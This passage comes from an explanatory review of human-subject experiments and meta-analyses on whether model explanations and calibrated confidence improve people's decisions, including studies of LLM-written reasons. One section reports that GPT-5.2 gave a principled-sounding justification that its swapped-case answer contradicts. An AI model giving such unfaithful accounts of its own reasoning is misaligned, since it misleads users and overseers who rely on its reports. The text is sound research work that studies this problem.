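| Prediction and a statement that the model is about 87% accurate | 74.6% |

Adding highlights to the prediction raised people's accuracy by 10.6 percentage points, almost as much as the prediction alone had raised it over no help. Without a prediction, highlights improved accuracy only slightly. But one sentence about the model's accuracy helped people at least as much as the highlights did, although it was the same for every review and so could not help anyone tell a right prediction from a wrong one.

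Lai and Tan also tried highlighting words at random. Guo and colleagues later reanalysed the experiment and estimated how much each explanation raised accuracy compared with showing the prediction alone. The real highlights raised it by 0.10 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.13), the similar reviews by 0.08 (0.04 to 0.11) and the random highlights by 0.07 (0.03 to 0.10). They call the real highlights LIME explanations in their main text, but their appendix and the original study describe them as the classifier's own weights. For a linear classifier, LIME should pick out much the same words.

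A short calculation shows how random highlights could help. The task had only two possible answers, so people who followed the model were right whenever it was right, and people who rejected its answer were right whenever it was wrong. If they followed a share f of the predictions, and followed right and wrong ones equally often, their accuracy would be

accuracy = 0.87 · f + 0.13 · (1 − f)

Participants followed 78.7% of the predictions with real highlights and 73.4% with random ones. The formula gives accuracies of 71.2% and 67.3% for these rates, close to the actual 72.5% and roughly 69%. People shown the prediction without highlights scored 61.9%, which corresponds to following about 66% of predictions. Most of the gain from either kind of highlight could therefore come from people following the model more often, without learning anything about the review.

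Lai and Tan compare the effect of the random highlights to a placebo. Other uninformative additions had a similar effect. Participants followed the model more often when they read that it was about 50% accurate than when they read nothing about its accuracy, even though a model with that accuracy is useless in this task. The effect disappeared when they also read that this meant being right 5 times out of 10.

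People followed the model more often with real highlights than with random ones, so the content of the highlights had some effect. But that doesn't mean they helped people choose which predictions to follow. In all five versions that included a prediction, participants followed right predictions more often than wrong ones, though the difference was statistically significant only in the version that stated the model's 87% accuracy and the version with random highlights.

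Persuasion helped here because the participants relied on the model too little. Anyone who had followed every prediction would have scored 87%, well above the score of any group.

### When people are as good as the model

Bansal and colleagues tested whether explanations would still help when people gained nothing by blindly following the model. They recruited 1,626 people for three tasks: classifying beer reviews as positive or negative, classifying book reviews the same way, and answering multiple-choice questions from the LSAT. For each kind of review, they chose 50 examples that their classifier labeled with 84% accuracy. People in a pilot had scored 87% on the beer reviews and 85% on the book reviews. On the 20 LSAT questions, the model scored 65% and people 67%. Participants earned a bonus for scoring above 90% on the reviews, which they could not do by copying the model.

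Every group that had the model's help saw its prediction with a confidence score. Some groups also saw LIME highlights, either for the predicted answer or for both answers. No automatic method gave reasonable explanations for the exam questions, so one of the researchers wrote short arguments instead. About 100 people completed each version of each task.

On the beer reviews, people scored 82% alone and 89% when they saw the model's prediction and confidence. Adding LIME highlights for the predicted answer gave 88%, a difference well within chance. Both assisted groups beat the model's own 84%, but the explanations did not contribute to that gain. Explanations brought no significant improvement on the other two tasks either.

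The confidence score may have left little for an explanation to add. Of the classifier's eight mistakes on the beer reviews, seven were among the 25 reviews with the lowest confidence. Someone who followed the model on the other 25 would get 24 right. If they judged the uncertain 25 themselves with the usual accuracy of 82%, they would get another 20.5 right on average, for a total of 44.5 out of 50, or 89%. The group without explanations had the same score. Participants probably didn't follow such a neat rule, and the uncertain reviews may have been harder for people as well. Still, the calculation shows how much a calibrated score can help people who have some skill of their own.

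The unchanged average also combined two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and exam questions, people who saw an explanation of the predicted answer were more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong, because the explanation made them more likely to accept the prediction in both cases. On the book reviews, explanations instead improved accuracy by 5% when the model was wrong. Most people could spot those mistakes unaided. Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants, who learned after every answer whether it was correct, came to rely on the model less.

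The team also tried an adaptive version, which highlighted the evidence for both answers only when the model's confidence was below its median. People then agreed less often with the uncertain predictions, as intended. This could help only if they then found the right answer themselves, and their accuracy did not improve significantly.

Participants did no better than with LIME even when a researcher picked out the most convincing phrases by hand. But they liked this version, so a supplier who tested explanations with a satisfaction survey would have concluded that they worked. On the beer reviews, 70% of these participants called the model's assistance useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only the prediction and confidence, and the gap was similar in the other tasks.

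In their reanalysis of the two kinds of review, Guo and colleagues estimate that the explanations changed accuracy by between −0.02 and 0.01. They attribute the contrast with the fake hotel reviews to how well people already used the available information. In the hotel task, people deciding without explanations achieved only about a fifth of the theoretic value, the most that anyone could gain from the information in the reviews. In the sentiment tasks, the explanations contained hardly any useful information that people weren't already using. Guo and colleagues argue that researchers could have predicted the disappointing result from a pilot without explanations.

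### When the explanation is exact

LIME only approximates a model, so inaccurate explanations might still account for the failure. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues avoided this problem in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) by showing people the model itself. In four experiments, 3,800 crowd workers estimated New York apartment prices with help from a linear regression. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance, so they could not choose them to fit the results.

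Some participants saw the formula, and others saw only its prediction. The formula used either two features or eight, but everyone saw all eight facts about each apartment. The two-feature formula added $350,000 for every bathroom and $1,000 for every square foot. The researchers chose the ordinary apartments so that both formulas gave the same rounded price, which meant that any difference between the groups came from how they saw the model and not from the quality of its predictions.

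People who saw the short formula were better at guessing what the model would predict. They did not follow the model more closely on ordinary apartments, although doing so would have made their estimates more accurate. People who had a model's help were more accurate than those without one, but less accurate than the model itself. The long formula seems to have hindered people. In the first two experiments, those who saw it made the largest errors on ordinary apartments, though the researchers had not planned this comparison.

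The most important test was an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added over a million dollars for the bathrooms alone and priced the apartment far too high. In the first experiment, people who saw the model's formula corrected the price less than people who saw only the prediction, even though the formula contained everything they needed to notice the error. The result was the same in the second experiment, which scaled the prices down to typical American levels.

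In the third experiment, participants estimated all the prices themselves before they knew that a model would help them. This allowed the researchers to calculate the weight of advice, which measures how far people move towards a recommendation:

weight of advice = |u₂ − u₁| / |m − u₁|

Here u₁ is the person's first estimate, m is the model's prediction and u₂ is the person's final estimate. Someone who starts at $800,000, sees a prediction of $1,200,000 and settles on $1,000,000 gives the advice a weight of 0.5. People who saw the short formula gave the advice about the same weight as people who saw the eight-feature model as a black box. This time, seeing the formula did not make people worse at correcting the model's price for the strange apartment.

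Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the formula had distracted people from the apartment's details, and that making their own estimate first had forced people to look at those details. Their fourth experiment tested this. As before, when there was no warning, people who saw the formula corrected the model's errors less than people who didn't. When a message pointed out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, everyone's estimates improved and the formula no longer made a significant difference.

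These results concern lay people using a simple regression, and a surveyor who works with such formulas every day might use them better. They do show that an accurate explanation is not enough to help people catch a model's mistakes. The formula was very useful to the researchers, however, who had read it to work out which apartments the model would misprice. The committee that inspects a model has the same task and has time to search for cases the model handles badly, whereas a person deciding on a single case has to notice that it is one of them.

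### When the explanation is nonsense

If people use explanations to judge predictions, a nonsensical explanation should make them suspicious. Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020) tested this in *Are Visual Explanations Useful?* by asking 1,058 crowd workers to guess people's ages from photographs. The model was about as accurate as people, and the researchers chose the photographs so that it had been more accurate than earlier human guesses on half of them and less accurate on the rest.

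All participants who had help saw predictions from the same good model, but the explanations differed. One group saw heat maps of that model, which mostly highlighted the eyes, wrinkles and mouth. A second group saw maps from a faulty model, which the researchers had trained on photographs whose background brightness depended on the person's age. These maps often highlighted the wall behind the person. A third group saw random blotches near the edge of the picture. The real maps came from integrated gradients, a method that uses a network's internals, so the study did not test LIME or Kernel SHAP.

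| What participants saw with the photograph | Average error in years | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.0 | 9.4–10.5 |
| Prediction | 8.4 | 7.8–9.0 |
| Prediction and map of the same model | 8.0 | 7.5–8.5 |
| Prediction and map of the faulty model | 8.5 | 8.0–9.1 |
| Prediction and random map | 8.7 | 8.1–9.2 |

The model alone had an average error of 8.5 years. Its predictions helped people who would have guessed badly, but increased errors where people tended to guess well and the model didn't. None of the maps changed accuracy significantly compared with the prediction alone. The error was 8.0 years both with the real maps and with a version that gave the model a name, Pat, and a picture.

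Chu and colleagues measured trust by how close people's guesses were to the model's, and the nonsensical maps did not significantly reduce it either. People rated the real maps 5.37 out of 7 for how understandable and reasonable they were, the faulty model's maps 5.05 and the random maps 4.71. Some participants noticed that the highlighting was in the wrong place, but one of them accepted the predictions anyway because the ages sounded mostly correct.

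The experiment could reliably detect a difference of one year, so it may have missed smaller effects. The average errors were in the expected order, from real maps to random ones. The data also cannot rule out a loss of trust of up to about a year and a half with the random maps.

Ignoring a senseless map also did participants no harm, because the prediction still came from the good model. The danger is in using a model that really does estimate age from the wall. Its map would look just like the one these participants accepted, so they would have had little protection against its predictions.

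### How to read an effect size

These experiments measured their results in correct answers, dollars and years. To combine such results, a meta-analysis, which pools the findings of many studies, first converts them to a common scale. The usual one is the standardised mean difference:

d = (mean of one group − mean of the other) / s

where s is the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals within a group differ from one another. An effect of 0.5 means that the groups' averages are half a standard deviation apart. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

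On the beer reviews, for example, people working alone averaged 82% with a standard deviation of 9 points, and people shown the prediction and confidence averaged 89% with a standard deviation of 5. Dividing the 7-point difference by the combined standard deviation of about 7.3 gives an effect of nearly 1 for the model's help. Adding LIME highlights lowered the average by 1 point, an effect of about −0.2 given those two groups' combined standard deviation of about 5.5. Both effects are rough because the published averages are rounded.

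Small experiments tend to overstate d, so the meta-analyses below use a corrected version called Hedges' g:

g ≈ d · (1 − 3 / (4N − 9))

With N = 20 participants in total, the correction shrinks the effect by about 4%. With 200 it hardly matters.

We can also express an effect as the chance that a random person from the group with help does better than a random person from the group without it. If the scores in both groups follow a normal distribution with the same spread, this chance is 50% for an effect of 0, about 53% for 0.1 and 64% for 0.5.

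Effect sizes are hard to use in practical decisions because they depend on how much people's scores vary. A gain of one percentage point is an effect of 0.2 if the standard deviation of those scores is 5 points, but 0.05 if it is 20. A hospital has to convert the effect back into the number of patients who would get a better decision.

### The average effect of adding an explanation

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled 33 studies from 27 articles. All used classification tasks and assigned each participant to only one condition, so practice with one kind of help could not affect results with another. The studies compared explained predictions with no help in 4,589 people, and with predictions alone in 7,706.

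| Prediction with explanation compared with | Pooled effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| Prediction alone | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| Prediction alone, without studies at high risk of bias | 0.07 | −0.01 to 0.15 |
| Prediction alone, only studies at low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |

If people's accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, showing them a prediction with an explanation raises it by about 5 points compared with no help, but by less than 1 point compared with the prediction alone. The prediction accounts for most of the gain, but subtracting one figure from the other would not give its exact effect because the figures come from partly different sets of studies.

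The risk of bias depends on factors such as how researchers assigned people to groups, whether they excluded participants afterwards, and whether they reported results selectively. The four studies at high risk had an average effect of 0.28, several times that of the careful studies. Without those four, the interval for the effect of explanations just includes zero and excludes anything above 0.15, so the average benefit is small at best.

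Haag estimates that about half of the variation among the comparisons of explained predictions with predictions alone reflects real differences rather than chance. Most of that variation came from five unusual results. Leaving them out reduced the share to 15% and barely changed the pooled effect, which was then 0.10. Explanations therefore seem to do little in most settings, though their effect seems quite different in a few. The fake hotel reviews show how explanations can help more when people rely too little on a good model.

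The kind of explanation made no significant difference. Feature attributions had an effect of 0.11, examples 0.07 and counterfactuals −0.02. The interval for counterfactuals runs from −0.26 to 0.21, so their effect could be a modest benefit or a modest harm. The studies measured only whether people classified cases correctly, so they would not capture other benefits a counterfactual could have, such as showing a refused applicant how to get a loan.

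Haag treated all groups without explanations alike, whether or not they saw the model's confidence. Explanations had much more room to improve decisions in Lai and Tan's experiment, where the group without them saw only a prediction, than in Bansal and colleagues', where that group also saw a calibrated confidence score. A hospital whose model already displays a calibrated probability may therefore gain less from explanations than the pooled figure of 0.09 suggests.

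### Whether people and models together beat the better of the two

Haag's analysis covers the benefit of an explanation, but not whether the person should be involved at all. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) examined that question in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* They collected 370 effects from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. Some of the experiments used explanations and others didn't.

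People and systems together did better than people alone, with an effect of 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74), although there were signs that journals had favoured positive results for this comparison. On average, they did worse than the better of the two working alone, with an effect of −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07). In most of these experiments, the organisation running the task would have made fewer mistakes by using only the better of the two.

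Whether combining people with the system improved performance depended strongly on which was better alone. The combination outperformed people alone when people were better (effect size 0.46), but did worse than the system alone when the system was better (effect size -0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with a study that used the same design for several tasks.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
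|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

In over 95% of the systems in the analysis, people made the final decision. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at recognising when the model is wrong. People who can barely do the task, like those judging hotel reviews, have no basis for choosing between their own answer and the model's. If this is right, explanations would be least effective for the users who need the most help. It would also mean that improving a model can turn a combination that does better than both the person and the model into one that does worse than the model alone.

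Synergy did not differ significantly between experiments with and without explanations, or between those with and without confidence scores. This evidence is weaker than Haag's, because experiments with explanations may also have differed from the others in their tasks, models and participants. Haag pooled comparisons made within the same study. But in both analyses, explanations made little difference on average.

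The crowd workers in the four experiments described above may not represent doctors or loan officers. Vaccaro and colleagues' collection also included experiments with doctors and students, and the type of participant did not significantly affect the results either. Professionals may still use a model differently from crowd workers, but this finding gives no reason to expect that expertise alone will make a combination of person and model succeed.

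A lack of synergy also doesn't justify removing the doctor where the law requires one, or where a doctor can prevent rare but disastrous errors that barely affect average accuracy. In such cases, Vaccaro and colleagues also consider the comparison with people alone appropriate.

### Whether people need to learn from the results

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human—AI synergy*, object that these experiments gave people little chance to learn how to use a model. They re-examined all 74 papers in Vaccaro and colleagues' analysis. The typical study had one session of about 30 cases, with no practice, and participants never found out whether their answers were right. Only ten papers included conditions in which people learned the correct answer after each case.

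An explanation may well be hard to use without feedback. Someone who sees that a model relies on the word "Chicago" needs to know how often predictions based on that word are right, and could learn this from 50 reviews with the correct answers.

In Berger and colleagues' reanalysis, experiments that provided explanations without feedback averaged a synergy of −0.31, with a 95% credible interval (the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval) from −0.48 to −0.11. Experiments with both explanations and feedback averaged 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48). The estimated difference was 0.60, with a 97% probability of being positive. The data favoured statistical models in which feedback mattered over models in which it didn't by a factor of 21. In experiments without explanations, feedback appeared to make no difference.

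Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations increase synergy only when people can learn from feedback how reliable the model is. The evidence for this is only suggestive. The positive estimate rests on 24 effects, compared with 148 for explanations without feedback, and its interval includes zero. None of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so the experiments that provided it may have differed from the others in other ways. The pattern remained when Berger and colleagues checked the characteristics recorded in the earlier meta-analysis, but unrecorded differences could still explain it.

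In an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, participants received feedback after every review. The groups that saw explanations outperformed both the model and people working alone, but so did the group that saw only the model's prediction and confidence. The explanations contributed nothing to this improvement, so outperforming both the model and people alone is not by itself evidence that explanations help.

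However, the feedback studies may understate what people can learn, because most of them reported only the average over a whole session, including the early cases, before participants had learned anything. In the three studies that Berger and colleagues could follow case by case, participants gradually aligned their answers with a model that was better than they were, provided they had informative signals to learn from.

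Settling the question would take an experiment that randomly assigns both explanations and feedback. Four groups would be enough: one with neither, one with each alone, and one with both. The quantity of interest is

(both − feedback alone) − (explanation alone − neither)

where each term is a group's average performance and all groups see the model's predictions. The first bracket is the benefit of an explanation to people who receive feedback, and the second is its benefit to people who don't. Berger and colleagues' hypothesis requires the first to be positive and larger than the second.

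Even a clear result in favour of feedback would be easier to apply in some jobs than in others. Berger and colleagues note that people learn poorly from feedback that is late or unreliable. A radiologist may get a biopsy result within days, but a lender often waits years to learn whether a borrower will repay, and never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

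## When a language model writes the explanation

The explanations in the experiments so far were mostly highlighted words, heat maps and formulas. A language model can instead explain an answer in sentences. A closed language model is a black box, and its users may get three different things called explanations. The first is an attribution that someone computed by changing the prompt, the text sent to the model. The second is the reasons the model wrote for its own answer. The third is prose that a language model wrote about another model's prediction, such as a credit score.

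### Changing the prompt

Perturbation works for language models much as it does for classifiers. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) splits a prompt into three components, removes each in turn, asks the model five times and counts how often the answer changes. One prompt asked how many hours two people need for a puzzle of 360 pieces if one places 4 pieces a minute and the other half as many. It also included an instruction to give a smaller number than the calculation suggested. The model did not follow that instruction and gave the correct answer, 1, all five times. With the puzzle's size and the rates removed, it still answered 1 four times and 2 once.

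The correct answer depends entirely on the numbers the researchers removed, but removing them changed only one of five answers, perhaps because one hour is a natural guess. Even that change may be random, because a language model can answer the same prompt differently. If a model departs from its usual answer 5% of the time, at least one of five answers will differ in 23% of tests, even when the removed text has no influence.

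Any change in wording may also alter a model's answer. *Compared to What?* (2026) therefore compares the edit of interest with edits that should not affect the answer. If changing an applicant's gender alters 8% of a model's loan decisions, and rephrasing a sentence without changing its meaning alters 7%, the 8% is poor evidence that gender matters.

If the provider discloses probabilities, a user can measure influence more finely. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) scores each token (a word or part of a word) by how much it raises the probability of the response:

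A_μ = log [ P(response | prompt) / P(response | prompt without token μ) ]

If a response has a probability of 0.60 with the token and 0.15 without it, the score is log 4, or about 1.39. A user who can't see the probabilities can estimate them for short answers by asking repeatedly, but a long response will rarely come out the same twice. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) avoids repeated queries by training a surrogate on recorded prompts and responses. The surrogate scores how well each sentence of a prompt fits each sentence of a response. Like any surrogate, it explains the language model only to the extent that it imitates the model's behavior.

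Scores for separate words also miss connections between them. For example, a name can affect a fact-checking model's prediction because it appears in both the claim and the evidence (Sun, 2026, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*).

### Why written reasons may not match the model

A language model can write its reasons before the answer (chain-of-thought) or after it. Either way, it generates them like any other text, by repeatedly choosing a likely next token. LIME fits its weights to the model's outputs, but no step in writing reasons compares them with whatever led to the answer. Reasons written beforehand can influence the answer, because the model continues from them, but they may leave out other influences. Asking the model whether its reasons are accurate only produces more text from the process being examined. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box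 Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* also points out this circularity.

Sun distinguishes an explanation's plausibility (how coherent and understandable it seems to people) from its faithfulness to the model and its usefulness for a task. Fluent writing makes an explanation more plausible but not more faithful.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from GPT-5.2. The model had to choose between letting a car continue, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It chose to continue and explained that, with equal numbers on both sides, it followed the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve, so this reasonable-sounding principle cannot have decided both cases.

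### Prose about another model's prediction

When a language model describes another model's prediction, it usually starts from an explanation that has already been computed. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Kozuch Dhooghe et al., 2026) describes Explingo, in which one language model turns SHAP values into a narrative and another grades the narrative for accuracy, completeness, fluency and conciseness. The grader can catch a sentence that misstates a SHAP value, but readers may still misunderstand a correct one. In the earlier loan example, a narrative stating that the late payment "added 0.35 to your risk" would match its Shapley value, but the applicant might not realise that correcting the record would lower the score by 0.50.

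The other system, XAIStories, made explanations more convincing. In its evaluation, general users preferred the narratives to the bare SHAP output in 93% of cases and to the counterfactuals alone in 90%. The SHAP narratives greatly improved people's understanding of the model's reasoning but did not affect whether their decisions agreed with the model's.

### Testing written reasons by changing the input

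A user can test a written reason by working out what it implies for a slightly different case and giving the model that case. If the written reason for refusing a loan is high debt, the user can lower the debt in the application and ask again, then restore it and change the postcode. If the answer changes with the postcode, a reason that mentions only debt was incomplete. If the answer stays the same when the debt is lowered, that is weaker evidence against the reason, because something else in the application, such as a late payment, may also be enough for a refusal. As with any change to a prompt, the user should repeat each question and include some harmless edits for comparison.

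Mayne and colleagues applied this idea to 18 models, including leading ones from late 2025, with 7,000 pairs of similar cases. Most came from real data on subjects such as heart disease, income and staff turnover, and differed in at most two features. A second language model, the predictor, saw one case and the tested model's answer, and guessed the answer to the other case. It did this with and without the tested model's explanation. The researchers measured how much of the possible improvement the explanation delivered:

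gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise the predictor's accuracy from 80% to 85%, the gain is 0.05 / 0.20, or 25%. The actual gains ranged from 11% to 37%, so every model's explanations contained some useful information about its behaviour. But depending on the model, 5% to 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. The average gain was lowest for moral dilemmas like the one above (6%) and highest for diabetes (43%).

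Some of the remaining errors were unavoidable because the tested models did not always give the same answer to the same question. For one model, Qwen3-32B, always predicting its most likely answer would have achieved a gain of 78%, compared with the actual 36%, so inconsistent answers explain only part of the shortfall.

Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one written by a model from another family that had given the same answer. The gain fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, from 30–36% to 28–33%. They take the consistent difference as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. But explanations from the other model, which could only guess at the reasons, still produced around nine tenths of the gain, so most of the information in these explanations was about why a competent model might give such an answer.

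The predictors in this study were language models, which may use explanations better than people do. Hong and Roth (2026) tested both people and language models in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* They asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers to variations of yes-or-no questions, first without its explanation and then with it. Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 15 more correct predictions in 700, while average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. Language models doing the same task improved by 15 to 31 percentage points on average.

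An explanation helped people when it stated a criterion that also applied to the new question. Sometimes an explanation led people to change a correct prediction to a wrong one. One participant read that mail carriers had a less dangerous job than some others, and concluded that the model would call police work dangerous. Participants' confidence did not reliably indicate whether an explanation had helped them.

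A more direct test is to ask the model for a counterfactual, an edit to the text that would change its answer, and then give it the edited text. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models this way on film reviews and on judging whether one sentence follows from another. The share of edits that changed the answer rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size.

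The researchers also asked the model to identify its main reasons before making the edit. The edits became smaller and overlapped more with the words people had marked as important, but they changed the model's answer less often. Someone judging by appearance would have preferred these less accurate explanations. Submitting the edited text to the model to see whether its answer changes avoids this mistake.

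### Whether prose improves decisions

In the next four studies, the model that made the prediction also wrote the explanation. The studies show whether these explanations help people decide, compared with seeing only the prediction.

In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) asked 27 students to find the missing panel in grids of abstract figures. The students answered alone, saw the model's answer, and then saw an explanation. They could revise their answer each time and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

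| Stage | Correct answers | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the prediction | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The prediction significantly improved accuracy (p < 0.001). The explanation significantly increased confidence (p = 0.010), while accuracy fell by one percentage point, a change well within chance (p = 0.960). These figures combine written explanations with heat maps. Some of the added confidence may have come from looking at each puzzle a third time, since no group took a third look without an explanation.

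A second experiment with 100 students compared separate groups on similar puzzles. People without help got 24.6% right, and those shown the model's prediction got between 53.5% and 60.5%. Adding a written explanation, a heat map or its probabilities made no significant difference.

Marusich and colleagues varied how persuasive the explanations were. Their 320 participants decided whether people earned above a certain income or whether students would pass a course, with predictions from GPT-4o. One group saw only the prediction, while the others also saw a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation. The researchers expected more persuasive explanations to increase reliance, but only the neutral ones increased it significantly compared with the prediction alone (p = 0.03). Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. In an exploratory analysis, people who saw explanations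 followed more of both the wrong and the right predictions.

Participants in this experiment learned after every decision whether they had been right. The result therefore counts against the hypothesis of Berger and colleagues, described in the previous section, that explanations help people who get feedback. But each person made only 20 decisions after six practice ones, which may not be enough to learn when an explanation is a sign that the prediction is right.

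Explanations did improve results in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* by Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026). GPT-5.1 used two modalities, photographs and technical details, to judge whether a used car was overpriced, and 240 people decided whether to agree. Half of them saw only its overall judgement, and half also saw separate judgements based on the photographs and on the details. Some people in each half also got written explanations.

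Explanations raised the share of correct decisions, the researchers' measure of appropriate reliance, from 61.8% to 63.9% in the first half and from 63.1% to 66.9% in the second. The combined effect was significant in the preregistered one-sided test (p = 0.025) but only borderline in a two-sided test.

The gain came from people agreeing with the model more often. With explanations, they followed 74.6% of the right advice, compared with 69.9% without them, a significant increase. They overrode 37.7% of the wrong advice, compared with 40.0% without explanations, but this difference was not significant. Since the advice was right for 75% of the cars, agreeing more often raised accuracy, though following all the advice would have been more accurate than any group was. Mishra and colleagues therefore do not attribute the improvement to a better ability to tell right advice from wrong.

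Showing the separate judgements had a clearer drawback. When the judgements from the photographs and the details agreed, seeing that agreement reduced the share of wrong advice that people overrode from 37.5% to 25.0%. The researchers had chosen the cars so that the advice was equally accurate whether or not the judgements agreed. Both judgements also came from the same model, so their agreement was weaker confirmation than agreement between two independent appraisers would be.

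### Prose or the underlying evidence

A user who wants to know whether an answer is right may learn more from its sources than from a summary of the model's reasons. In *Show me the evidence*, also a chapter of Sun's thesis, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people eight claims to check. For each claim, participants saw a language model's true-or-false verdict and its certainty as a percentage, and they could open the two documents the model had used. One group also saw an explanation of the verdict, and another saw an explanation of the model's uncertainty. Participants chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

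The explanations had no significant effect on this choice. Overall, participants used 73% of the correct verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones. Participants without explanations, however, were more likely to open all the evidence documents (83%) than those given an explanation of the verdict (57%) or of the uncertainty (55%). Participants who trusted the system more also reported using the evidence less, though this correlation was weak.

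Reading less may be efficient if the explanation summarises the documents correctly. The study found no significant rise in the use of wrong verdicts, though it was designed to detect medium-sized effects and could have missed a small one. But a person who reads only the explanation cannot notice what it leaves out. Some participants found errors in the model's logic by comparing the explanation with the documents.

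How the system presented the evidence probably mattered too. About two thirds of participants opened both documents for every claim. In earlier studies that supplied links to outside sources, people followed only 10% to 28% of the links. Warren and colleagues put the documents on the same screen as the verdict, and the task gave participants little else to do.

### When people can check the argument

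Written explanations were much more useful in a third experiment by Cohen and colleagues, in which 80 students, in groups of 20, answered ten LSAT logical reasoning questions. ChatGPT-5 supplied the predictions, and the researchers chose questions so that it was right on six and wrong on four.

| What students saw | Correct answers | Followed right predictions | Corrected wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
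| Prediction | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| Prediction and the model's probabilities | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |
| Prediction and an explanation by an expert | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| Prediction and an explanation by the model | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |

The model's explanations raised the students' accuracy by 24 percentage points compared with showing them the prediction alone. Sixteen of those points came from following more of the right predictions, and eight from correcting more of the wrong ones. The students also did better than the model, which scored 60%. In the studies of used cars, incomes and exam results, explanations did not help people catch mistakes as much.

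The overall advantage in accuracy was significant against every other group. It is less clear whether the improvement in correcting mistakes was significant. The paper reports the same test statistic for both, which looks like a copying error. The improvement is also based on only 80 predictions in each group, of which 38 were corrected in one and 22 in the other. No group worked without help, so the experiment cannot show whether these students would have beaten the model by themselves.

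The LSAT result fits Fok and Weld's argument that an explanation helps most when the user can verify the answer with it. An LSAT question's text contains everything needed to answer it, so a user can check each step of a written argument against the passage. When the prediction concerns a person's income or a student's exam result, a written argument is no easier to verify than a list of important features. A description of abstract figures may be hard to follow even when it is right, which could explain why prose did not help with the visual puzzles.

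Still, the subject alone does not explain the result. In Bansal and colleagues' earlier experiment with LSAT questions, arguments written by a person brought no significant improvement. Cohen and colleagues took their expert explanations from that study. The model's own explanations may have been better, but the new experiment also used different questions and participants.

Whether users can check an argument also depends on how easily they can find a mistake in it. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, tested this with 50 people and six formats for GPT-5's solutions to problems in arithmetic, logic and general knowledge. They inserted one error into some solutions and asked participants to find it. The table shows four of the formats.

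| Format | Preferred overall | Located the error | Saw an error in a correct solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 22% | 95.5% | 7.7% |
| A plan, then its execution | 26% | 57.1% | 19.2% |
| A series of smaller questions | 22% | 90.5% | 20.8% |
| A general template, then its application | 14% | 52.2% | 17.4% |

The format with a separate plan was the most popular but among the worst for locating errors. Participants most often named the series of smaller questions as the best format for locating mistakes, but it produced the most false alarms. With 50 participants, the false-alarm rates are based on few answers. A rate of 7.7% would correspond to 2 in 26, and 20.8% to 5 in 24. The gap between 95.5% and 57.1% in locating errors is less likely to be due to chance. The inserted errors were simple, either a wrong calculation or a false premise, and people may find a model's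 own mistakes harder to locate.

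## How to arrange a decision so that wrong predictions are caught

Explanations alone seldom help people notice a wrong prediction, so an organisation also has to decide what its staff see, when they see it and who makes the final decision. No arrangement tested so far works in every setting. In the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the changes being tested improved appropriate reliance in seven, worsened it in five and had no explicit effect in six. Twenty of the experiments used novices, so there is little evidence about professionals. A team has to weigh the drawbacks of each option and then test its choice on its own cases.

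### Show how likely the prediction is to be right

The easiest option is to display the model's calibrated confidence. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) tested this in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* with 72 crowd workers, who guessed whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants gave their own answer and then decided whether to use the model's instead. Half had to decide without seeing the model's answer. Some also saw the model's confidence, given as how many times out of ten it was right about similar people.

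Participants who saw the model's confidence used its answer more often when that confidence was above 80%. Participants who did not see it used the model's answer about equally often at every level of confidence, even though they learned the correct answer after each of 60 cases.

Displaying the model's confidence did not make final answers significantly more accurate. People usually agreed already with its high-confidence predictions, and they were unsure themselves about the cases where its confidence was low. At every level of confidence, they were right less often than the model. A low confidence figure gives users a reason to doubt a prediction, but they can only improve on it if they have information the model lacks. Zhang and colleagues tried to create this situation by training one version of the model without marital status and telling participants so. This made no significant difference,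 perhaps because that version was almost as accurate as the full one.

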